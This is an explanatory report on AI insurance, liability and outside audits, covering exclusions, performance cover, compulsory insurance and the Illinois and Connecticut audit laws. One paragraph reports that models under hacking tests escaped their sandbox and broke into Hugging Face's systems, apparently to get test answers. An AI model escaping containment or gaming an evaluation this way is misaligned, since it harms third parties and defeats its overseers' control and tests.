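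A duty to report missed payments would not address exclusions. According to Aon, the reinsurers knew that the policy excluded Colombia but not that LaMia was about to fly there. Officials in both countries knew about the flight, but they would not have learned of the exclusion from a certificate alone. LaMia knew both facts and would have risked losing the job by disclosing them.

López-Oliva and colleagues suggest software that would compare flight plans with policy terms. The software could easily flag an excluded country, but it would also need to record every exception a reinsurer grants by email. Lawyers have argued for years over whether the exclusion still applied to LaMia, and an official approving a departure could not have settled that. It would be simpler to require airlines to hold a policy without geographical exclusions for any route they want to fly.

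### What the families have received

On 1 December 2016 the reinsurers provisionally agreed to cover the claims, but they and Bisa later refused. The separate accident insurance for LaMia's crew paid in full, according to Aon.

The reinsurers set up what they called a humanitarian fund for the passengers' families, without accepting that the policy covered the crash. The inquiry's chair, Senator Jorginho Mello, told a hearing that the company's chief executive was worried that paying under the policy would set a precedent for other claims (Senado Federal, 2022). Lucas's report called the fund a "roguish expedient" for avoiding lawsuits.

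The first 24 families to sign received $225,000 each. Aviacionline's *Accidente del Chapecoense* reports that in 2022 the inquiry announced another $142,000 for each of them and said the other 44 families could receive $367,000 each. Mello said the amount could rise to about $441,000 if all 68 families joined. But in November 2026 Bahia Notícias' *Sem indenização, familiares de vítimas do voo da Chape devem aceitar acordo* again gave the figure as $225,000 per family, in return for dropping their lawsuits. At that amount, all 68 settlements would total $15.3 million, below even LaMia's $25 million limit. Tokio Marine says most families have accepted.

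Families who held out have so far fared no better. In Florida, Podhurst Orseck settled with LaMia and obtained judgments of $844 million for 43 victims, almost $20 million each. LaMia no longer operated and had little reason to contest the amount, so the figure is a poor guide to what a contested trial would have awarded. In 2021 Tokio Marine and Aon won English court orders that temporarily stopped the lawyers from pursuing the two companies in Florida.

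A Florida judge, Thomas Rebull, has since rejected the families' attempt to collect from the reinsurers. He ruled that they could not claim directly from a reinsurer and that disputes over the policy belonged in Bolivia's courts. He did not decide whether the policy covered the flight. The families have appealed, and the case has stalled. Bisa promised to pay compensation but never did, and it doesn't have the money, according to Bahia Notícias.

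Chapecoense itself may have to compensate some of the victims' families. On 1 December 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice began hearing a claim against the club by the son of Ari de Araújo Júnior, a cameraman who died on the flight (TVBV Online's *STJ julga responsabilidade da Chapecoense pela morte de cinegrafista em tragédia aérea* (2026)). Lower courts had cleared the club because it had carried journalists as a courtesy and nobody had shown it was at fault. The first judge to vote would treat the club as the carrier under the contract and award the son 200,000 reais. A second judge asked for more time, which halted the hearing.

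## What insurers and lenders do with judgments of AI safety

Insurers rarely assess AI as closely as LaMia's reinsurers assessed the airline when they decided which of its flights worried them. Some insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI from their policies, and most sell policies that don't mention it. A few specialist insurers test an AI system before they cover it, and so far only they have much use for a judgment of whether it is safe.

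### Exclusions and silence

Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three:

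| ISO form | Harm it excludes | Part of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | General liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so under the second form a firm would lose its cover if its chatbot libelled someone but keep it if the chatbot's bad advice injured someone.

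The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insured firm could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, it would exclude a shareholder lawsuit against an executive who exaggerated what the company's AI could do or disclosed too little about it.

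State regulators review AI exclusions before insurers use them. CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, and says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed such requests in 2026. CSIS concludes that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing coverage, and that exclusions could become the norm when policies are next renewed.

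Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND also read the filings but reached a different conclusion. Their September 2026 study, which Hinton summarises, divides insurers into those that exclude AI, those that expressly cover it, and those whose policies do neither, which is the largest group.

Regulators can approve most requests to exclude AI even if few insurers have permission to exclude it, because the approval rate counts only insurers that ask. If 75 of 1,000 insurers request an exclusion and regulators approve 60, the approval rate is 80%, but only 6% of insurers have permission to exclude AI. Some insurers with permission may never use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO forms.

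RAND used filings from the admitted market, where state-licensed insurers submit their wording, to identify insurers that exclude AI, and inferred the silent group by elimination. Its count could therefore miss insurers outside that market that exclude AI. Still, at the end of 2026, the evidence that insurers have permission to exclude AI is much stronger than the evidence that they are doing so.

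CSIS also reproduces a chart, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that shows whether eight kinds of corporate insurance policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. The policies exclude 90 of the 112 combinations. This makes the gap in coverage look bigger than it is, because firms buy different policies for different purposes. A firm sued over a biased hiring tool needs its employment policy to pay, and it loses nothing if its product liability policy doesn't. The few AI risks that every policy in the chart excludes are more worrying.

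Neither an exclusion nor a silent policy rewards a firm for being careful. Suppose two hospitals use AI to read scans, and only one has had an outside reviewer test the system. An insurer that excludes AI covers neither hospital's AI. An insurer with a silent policy charges both hospitals the same premium, then either covers both or disputes both claims. The broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks.

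Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, partly because existing policies already cover much of the liability without saying so. This silent cover is reassuring for a firm that wants its claim paid, but less so for anyone hoping insurers will make AI safer, because an insurer can't set conditions on a risk it hasn't considered. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that blanket AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but firms that don't know whether they are insured would probably agree with him.

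### What the claims are about

Even if an insurer wanted to use safety evaluations, the evaluations wouldn't address most of the lawsuits AI companies face. RAND examined a database of 249 lawsuits over generative AI and found that in 150 of them (60%), the plaintiffs alleged infringement of intellectual property or improper training of a model. Testing whether a model helps with weapons or deceives its users doesn't show whether the developer had the right to copy the books used to train it.

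By contrast, 599 of the 713 generative AI incidents (84%) in a separate public database of harms involved misinformation or deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people. Few of these incidents seem to lead to lawsuits, perhaps because the victims can't find the culprit or the culprit has no money. An insurer pays for claims, so it has little financial reason to prevent harm that nobody sues over.

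CSIS partly attributes insurers' caution to growing litigation, citing an estimate that cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. RAND's breakdown weakens that explanation for most policyholders. A hospital or shop that uses a chatbot did not train the model, so an insurer can learn little about that policyholder's risk from the many copyright suits against developers.

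The size of past losses doesn't help much with pricing either. CSIS lists a C$812 loss for Air Canada over its chatbot, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to AI that confidently generates false content, but criminals used a deepfake to defraud Arup, and Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books used in training. An insurer would price those risks separately, as it does fire and theft. The range of losses within each would be narrower, but there would be even fewer past cases for estimating each one.

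### From a test result to a premium

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018, under the name aiSure. The insurer and customer agree on a measure, such as the system's error rate in a particular use, and a required level of performance. The policy pays if performance falls below that level. One policy covers an AI mortgage-screening tool, which Munich Re evaluated itself.

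Suppose an invented lender, Calder, uses such a tool on 100,000 applications a year. The insurer tests it on 2,000 past applications and finds 40 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. The margin of uncertainty depends on the size of the test:

standard error = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

The true rate on applications like these is therefore probably between about 1.4% and 2.6%. If the insurer had found 4 mistakes in 200 applications, the observed rate would still be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to about 4%.

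Calder and the insurer set the threshold at 3%, and the policy pays $500 for every mistake beyond it. If the error rate rises to 5% the following year, Calder has 2,000 excess mistakes and receives $1 million. If the insurer puts the chance of this at 10%, it expects to pay $100,000 a year. If a more thorough test lowers its estimate to 4%, it expects to pay $40,000. The test could therefore save Calder up to $60,000 a year, provided that the insurer passes on the difference.

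The result of the test on 200 applications also affects the insurance terms. The insurer could hardly accept a 3% threshold, because the tool might already exceed it. The insurer also has reason to ask Calder to report any change to the model, since the result applies only to the version tested.

Performance cover suits this kind of evaluation because screening mistakes are frequent, countable and fairly cheap. Calder produces more evidence in a week than an airline insurer gets from years of crashes. But nobody can test a model's chance of contributing to a deadly epidemic by counting past cases.

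The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco, instead ties its insurance to certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. A company earns the certificate through an outside audit of its safeguards and through tests that try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and its policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices.

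AIUC therefore influences both the verdict and its value. It gains a customer when an applicant passes, which might tempt it to be lenient, but a lenient standard also leads to more claims. The prospect of claims restrains AIUC less if it passes more of the losses to other insurers. Companies that never make a claim may still benefit from the certificate, because they can show it to cautious customers. Airlines similarly value IOSA registration more for codeshares than for any saving on insurance.

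No public data show that a developer with a safer model pays less for insurance. AIUC and Munich Re have a strong incentive to vary their prices with test results, but insurers don't publish individual quotes, so outsiders can't tell whether prices differ or by how much. Beazley, another insurer, asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI before offering cover. It could use the answers to set prices or only to reject the worst applicants.

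Specialist cover also leaves out many of the firms that use AI. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL added protection against poisoned training data and some regulatory violations, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a firm that uses ChatGPT doesn't qualify. The restriction makes sense for AXA XL because it can examine a model that its customer controls, but far more firms buy access to someone else's model.

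### What frontier developers can buy

The largest developers need much more than $50 million of cover. OpenAI reportedly obtained $300 million of cover, which would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

One cause of the shortage is that a single faulty model could harm thousands of insured firms at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims and will almost never get more than 130, so $130 million is enough to pay them. If all the losses come from one defect in a model that every customer uses, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now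 needs $10 billion to be able to pay every claim. An insurer that covers both the developer and its customers could receive claims from both for the same defect.

In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses the company's risks to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company's current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that a single insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

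Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for leaving something out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the limits of insurance, because it matches what Aon says and because Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) reports that shortfall in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* and adds that Anthropic has promised some indemnities without any upper limit.

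Such limited cover gives insurers little influence over a company as rich as Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion. A policy the size of OpenAI's would equal about 0.2% of that. If the insurer threatened to cancel the policy unless Anthropic delayed a new model, Anthropic could give up the policy and release the model anyway, unlike the airlines of September 2001, which could not keep flying without insurance.

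The prospectus says that Anthropic may delay or withhold a model if its evaluations show that more testing is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Evaluations can therefore affect a release without insurers being involved, but the company makes that decision itself.

Smaller firms depend on insurance much more, and developers' contracts leave them with most of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If a company paying $200,000 a year loses $5 million because of the model's mistake, OpenAI owes at most $200,000, and the company or its insurer bears at least $4.8 million. Large developers make an exception for intellectual property claims, which they defend customers against, but not for wrongful death or discrimination claims.

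The company that bears the $4.8 million loss would like to know whether the model is safe, but it can't inspect or change the model, and neither can its insurer. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and worn-out public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Developers can inspect their models and make them safer, but their contracts have removed much of their financial reason to do so.

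The law could change how much of the loss developers bear, but it has been slow to do so. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence. That is hard because the AI industry has no settled standard of care to compare the developer with. An insurer can only charge for losses that somebody can make its customer pay. Where claims are hard to win, even an accurate finding that a model is dangerous should barely affect the premium.

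### Trout's conditions

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if something is already making firms less careful than they should be, and only if insurers prevent more losses than moral hazard causes.

Suppose an uninsured industry causes $100 million of harm a year. Insurance makes its firms less careful, which adds $20 million. If insurers' inspections prevent $30 million, total harm falls to $90 million, so insurance has helped. If insurers only send out forms, which prevent $5 million, total harm rises to $115 million.

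Trout gives several reasons why AI developers may be too careless. A developer pays the whole cost of its safety research, but rivals benefit from the results. Developers are racing for customers, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. One company's disaster could damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A developer may also be unable to pay for the worst harm it could cause.

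Trout expects insurance to do more when bystanders are at risk, because bystanders, unlike customers, can't leave a company whose product hurts them. A recent example is the accident CSIS describes from July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI on this matter that it could threaten to cancel. It asked for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed by September.

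Whether insurers do enough to prevent losses depends on the customers, the risk, the insurers and the market. For frontier AI, Trout prefers a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only. A single insurer has a better reason to pay for prevention. If $10 million of safety research would save five competing insurers $6 million each, none of them will pay for it alone, but a single insurer would save the full $30 million and would fund it. It also would not risk losing customers to a rival that drops its conditions, as can happen in aviation when cover is cheap.

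Trout writes that the insurer would ideally be a mutual, which its customers own. Developers would then pay for one another's accidents, so they would have reason to watch one another. But they would also share an interest in not setting the standards too high. If all the members want to release models quickly, a mutual may not stop them, just as constructors and operators could together have dominated the British aircraft board.

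A monopoly insurer for developers won't appear by itself, so the proposal depends on a law. Trout now works at AIUC, but says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that the research was finished before that job began and that AIUC did not fund it. The conclusion doesn't obviously favor AIUC, since a mutual owned by developers might leave it little room in this part of the market. Any bias is more likely to come from a general enthusiasm for insurance.

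### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the usual model for how insurers may come to cover AI. Insurers sold the first narrow policies in the late 1990s. In the 2000s and 2010s they excluded digital losses from ordinary liability policies, and a specialist market grew to cover them. Large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 then gave insurers the data to price the risk. The market took about 20 years to mature, and Abraham and Sharkey put its current size in the United States at $16.6 billion. They expect AI insurance to develop in the same way.

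In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurance, despite the size of its market, largely failed to make anyone safer. Insurers competed on price and coverage, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals they were insuring against.

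Insurers often relied on questionnaires because they could not see inside a customer's network. In 2022 Travelers sued to rescind the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Travelers found that the company had used it only for its firewall, and the two agreed to cancel the policy. The threat of rescission, which Ben-Shahar and Logue count on, may have made other customers answer more carefully, but Travelers discovered this false answer only after the attack.

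CSIS makes two claims about the cyber market that are hard to reconcile. It first says that insurers' requirements determined corporate security in practice, and that insurance was the only regulator that moved as fast as the technology. Later it accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that insurers priced risk without disciplining it. Both claims are probably partly true. Insurers became noticeably stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020, and many began to require multi-factor authentication. That helped spread a useful precaution, but it took heavy losses to prompt the change, and competition has since given customers more choice. Aviation insurers' requirements for pilots have followed a similar cycle.

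Cyber insurance had poor prospects from the start by Trout's criteria. Insurers had many small customers, competed hard for them, and could lose the benefit of their advice when a customer moved to a rival at renewal. The risk kept changing because attackers adapted, and insurance itself could make victims more attractive targets for extortion. Trout's framework can therefore explain the failure, but only in hindsight. A better test would be a market where the framework predicted success before anyone knew the result.

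An insurer could put inspectors inside five frontier AI developers much more easily than inside 50,000 small businesses. But frontier AI would be harder to insure in other respects, because models change every few months, nobody has a record of past catastrophes, and capable AI agents can now run attacks that once needed a team of criminals. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to gather the data. CSIS agrees and also wants governments to license private verifiers, whose findings insurers could use.

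### The case for compulsory insurance

Developers that can do without insurance can ignore insurers unless the law requires them to be insured. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the machine learning behind current AI, has called for compulsory insurance modelled on that for nuclear power. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil and co-authors, recommends combining compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI with strict liability for some harms, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

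Trout thinks that if the law required every AI company to buy modest cover for everyday mistakes from any insurer it liked, companies would look for the cheapest policy and the insurer that asked the fewest questions, much as LaMia did under Bolivia's rules. Trout's narrow mandate would instead apply to a few developers and to catastrophic losses. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive can set money aside for a bad year, but it can't credibly refuse to cover its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting one up.

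The main objection is that the worst losses are larger than any insurer could pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the law requires $10 billion of cover, far more than anyone is known to have bought, the insurer's expected payment is

0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million

A fair premium would therefore reflect 1% of the harm. The developer's own money would matter more. With $131 billion to lose, its expected loss from the disaster is $13.1 million, although its other creditors would compete with the victims for that money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

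An insurer that expects to pay out $1 million a year on such disasters has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing them, even with $10 billion at stake. This weakens the argument supporters of a mandate can make that its main purpose is inspection and that an insurer with so much at stake will inspect carefully. The insurer would have much more reason to pay for inspection if the policy also covered smaller disasters, since a 1% annual chance of a $5 billion loss costs it $50 million a year on average. If the same safeguards prevent both kinds of disaster, the insurer may also reduce the risk of the larger ones, which it could never afford to cover.

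Weil's work on liability gives a way to bring the uninsurable harm into the insurable layer. When a developer causes an accident that it can pay for, and the accident came from behaviour that also risked a far worse one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose the developer in the example also has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident for related reasons. To charge it for the catastrophe as well, the courts would have to add

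$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

to the damages for the smaller accident. The developer's expected bill is then 0.01 × $10.5 billion = $105 million a year, exactly the harm it risks from the two events together. An insurer that covered this bill would have reason to care about the catastrophe, even though it would never pay for one.

The idea is ingenious, but it would be hard for courts and insurers to carry out. A judge would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Some American states don't allow insurance to pay punitive damages. The smaller accident now costs $10.5 billion, 35 times the cover OpenAI reportedly had. The method also works only if smaller accidents tend to come before catastrophes. A model that behaved well until it could do great damage would cause no smaller accident for a court to punish.

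Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks before by covering losses above a certain level themselves. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain did so for terrorism in 1993. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI but doubts that lawmakers can simply copy the nuclear scheme. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This is a strong objection to a scheme that covers everyone who uses AI. It is weaker against Trout's mandate, which would cover a handful of developers, though someone would still have to decide which losses a model had caused.

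A public guarantee would also bring back some of the carelessness that the mandate was meant to remove, because developers and insurers would both expect the government to pay for the worst outcomes. Charging them for the guarantee would help if the government could tell safe developers from dangerous ones, but to do that it would need the same evidence the insurers lack. In March 2026 four Chinese government agencies issued guidelines encouraging insurance for AI and other technologies to speed their adoption. More cover on easy terms would probably speed adoption, but it would also give firms less reason to seek a favorable safety review of their systems.

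### Credit ratings and loans

None of the main credit rating agencies is known to have changed a rating or an outlook because of an outside reviewer's finding about an AI model's safety. Moody's, S&P and Fitch could take such a finding into account, since their methods let them consider a company's management, lawsuits and likely costs. AM Best, which specialises in insurers, has a different reason to consider AI, because an insurer with thousands of policies that don't mention AI could face claims on many of them at once.

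The closest precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a company that keeps records on consumers' debts. In May 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook on Equifax from stable to negative and cited the breach, the first time it had given a cyberattack as a reason for such a change. An outlook indicates where a rating may go next, and Moody's did not change the rating itself.

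Moody's acted about 20 months after the breach became public, shortly after Equifax had set aside $690 million for lawsuits and fines. Equifax's security had been just as weak before the attack, when a warning could have helped. The episode suggests that a safety failure affects a company's credit once it costs the company enough money. It gives little reason to expect a rating agency to act on a reviewer's warning that a failure is likely.

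Credit rating agencies judge a company's ability to pay its debts, so a safety problem matters to a rating only if it threatens that ability. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about 1% of its funds on hand, so even a much larger loss might not endanger its lenders. But if a borrower has a 0.2% chance of default in a year, and a reviewer finds a further 0.1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it, the risk of default rises by half, which could justify a lower rating. Reviewers of AI models seldom express their conclusions as a yearly probability of disaster, however, and an agency that invented one would have trouble defending it to the borrower.

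Lenders could write their own terms, as Enron's lenders did. For example, a loan might fall due if a reviewer reported that a developer's model had failed a safety test. No loan to a frontier developer is publicly known to include such a clause, and it would be hard to draft one without a common safety scale like the rating scale for bonds. A pass-or-fail certificate such as AIUC-1 would be easier to cite, but it covers a particular AI agent, while a lender to the company that developed the underlying model mostly wants to know whether that company can repay.

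## Outside audits written into AI law

A developer rich enough to do without insurance can ignore an insurer's opinion of its models, but it can't lawfully ignore a statute. In 2026 Illinois and Connecticut passed laws that give outside reviews of AI a legal role, and members of Congress proposed a federal version. Some of these measures use an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or products. The consequences of a verdict differ a great deal:

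| Law or bill | What the reviewer judges | Legal consequence of the verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework | Publication, and possible fines for any breach the audit reveals | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Whether a model meets an IVO's state-approved standard | The certificate is evidence in some private lawsuits | Law; pilot starts in October 2027 |
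| FRONTIER Act (July text) | For the largest developers, whether safeguards are good enough | A report to the Commerce Department, which could suspend the model | Before Congress |
| California SB 813 | Whether the developer meets a private body's standards | Protection from lawsuits | Failed |

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own rules

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act puts its main duties on large frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are among them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

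From 1 January 2028 each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the risk in a specified way, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control.

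The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies and the security of unreleased models. But the Act only requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient.

Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it complied with these requirements. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and signs the report. The audit therefore mainly checks whether the developer followed commitments it wrote itself.

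Suppose one developer commits in its framework to six weeks of outside testing before each release, and a rival commits in its own to "appropriate" testing. The first developer tests a model for five weeks and the second for five days. The auditor must report the first developer's deviation but may well find that the second complied. This gives the first developer a reason to copy its rival's wording, which it may do at any time as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

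A compliance audit is still worth having because a company racing to release a model may quietly skip tests it has promised, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Checking whether a company kept its commitments also takes less guesswork than judging whether its model is safe, so a lenient auditor has less room to favor the company. Publishing the frameworks should also put some pressure on developers whose frameworks are vague, since anyone can compare them with their rivals'.

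The public and the state will see less than the auditor does. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, though it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

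The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit, failing to publish the report and breaking the framework are all violations. An unfavourable report is not a violation in itself, and it doesn't oblige the developer to delay or withdraw a model.

These fines are small for the companies that face them. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, keeping a promise to test it for another six weeks would delay 42 × $10 million = $420 million in revenue. Breaking the promise risks a fine of $1 million. Even if a court counted 100 separate violations, the fines would total at most $1 million + 99 × $3 million = $298 million.

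The audit's practical effect will therefore depend mostly on people outside the attorney general's office. The Act creates no new right to sue, but it leaves existing remedies in place, so an injured person could bring an ordinary negligence claim and try to use a published finding that the developer broke its own safety rules. Customers and insurers could also respond to such a finding. All of them would need the published report to remain informative after redactions.

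OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have done so because it requires little of companies that already have frameworks, or because they would like the states to agree on one set of rules. Illinois, California and New York use nearly identical definitions, and OpenAI has endorsed the result as a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The main difference is Illinois's audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither New York nor California requires an audit. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included an audit clause, but the final law does not.

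### Connecticut: a certificate as evidence in court

In the spring of 2026, Connecticut's legislature put its pilot scheme into SB 5, a law on online safety, then repealed that section and wrote a new one into HB 5222, a consumer protection law. The current version is section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). It takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

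The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant chooses the harms to guard against, proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and explains how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. The reviewer writes the standard and the state approves it, whereas in Illinois the developer writes it. Developers don't have to take part, and those that do can choose among as many as five standards, so they may prefer the easiest one.

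If somebody sues a company over an injury or property damage that a model caused, the company can show the court its certificate, but only if the certificate covers that harm. The Act doesn't specify how much weight the court should give it. The company can't use the certificate at all in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, and having one doesn't exempt the company from any rule.

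If a company expects a 40% chance of losing a $10 million injury claim, and a certificate would reduce this to 30%, the certificate is worth 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million to the company. The true effect could be much smaller. A company accused of carelessness could probably try to show a court a private certificate anyway, so Connecticut may mainly be adding the state's approval of the reviewer.

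The evidence rule also gives companies a reason to make the corrections an IVO requires. The rule doesn't apply to a company that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) takes this to mean that such a company can't use its certificate in court. In the example, a company that ignored a required correction would lose $1 million in expected savings, so it would make the correction if doing so cost less than $1 million.

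The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. By then it can count how many companies signed up, but it will probably be too early to tell how much a certificate helps a company in court. For that, the department would have to approve an IVO, the IVO would have to certify a model, the model would have to injure somebody, and the lawsuit would have to reach a verdict.

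### California's failed liability shield

California's SB 813 would have given a favourable verdict much more force. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes it as a way for developers to earn a shield from tort liability, the duty to pay for harm they cause. They would have qualified by meeting standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut's senators had also considered a "safe harbor program", a term that usually means legal protection for firms that meet a set standard. They removed it from SB 5 in the same amendment that added the pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026).

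For the company facing the $10 million claim, a complete shield would be worth 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million, four times as much as Connecticut's certificate. More companies would probably volunteer for review, but a company that should fail would also gain four times as much from a reviewer who passed it anyway.

Weil adds that a shield removes a company's incentive to take precautions beyond the reviewer's standard. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $500,000 and would reduce the expected damages from accidents by $1 million. A company that has to pay those damages will add the safeguard, but a shielded company will add it only if the standard requires it. The shield would therefore work well only if the standard listed nearly every precaution worth taking, which is hard to do for a technology that changes every few months.

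### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. The House referred it to two committees, and by early September nothing more had happened, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted it as one of three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress.

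The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have based audit requirements on developers' revenue and AI development spending for the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have needed an annual compliance audit almost identical to the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have had to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department.

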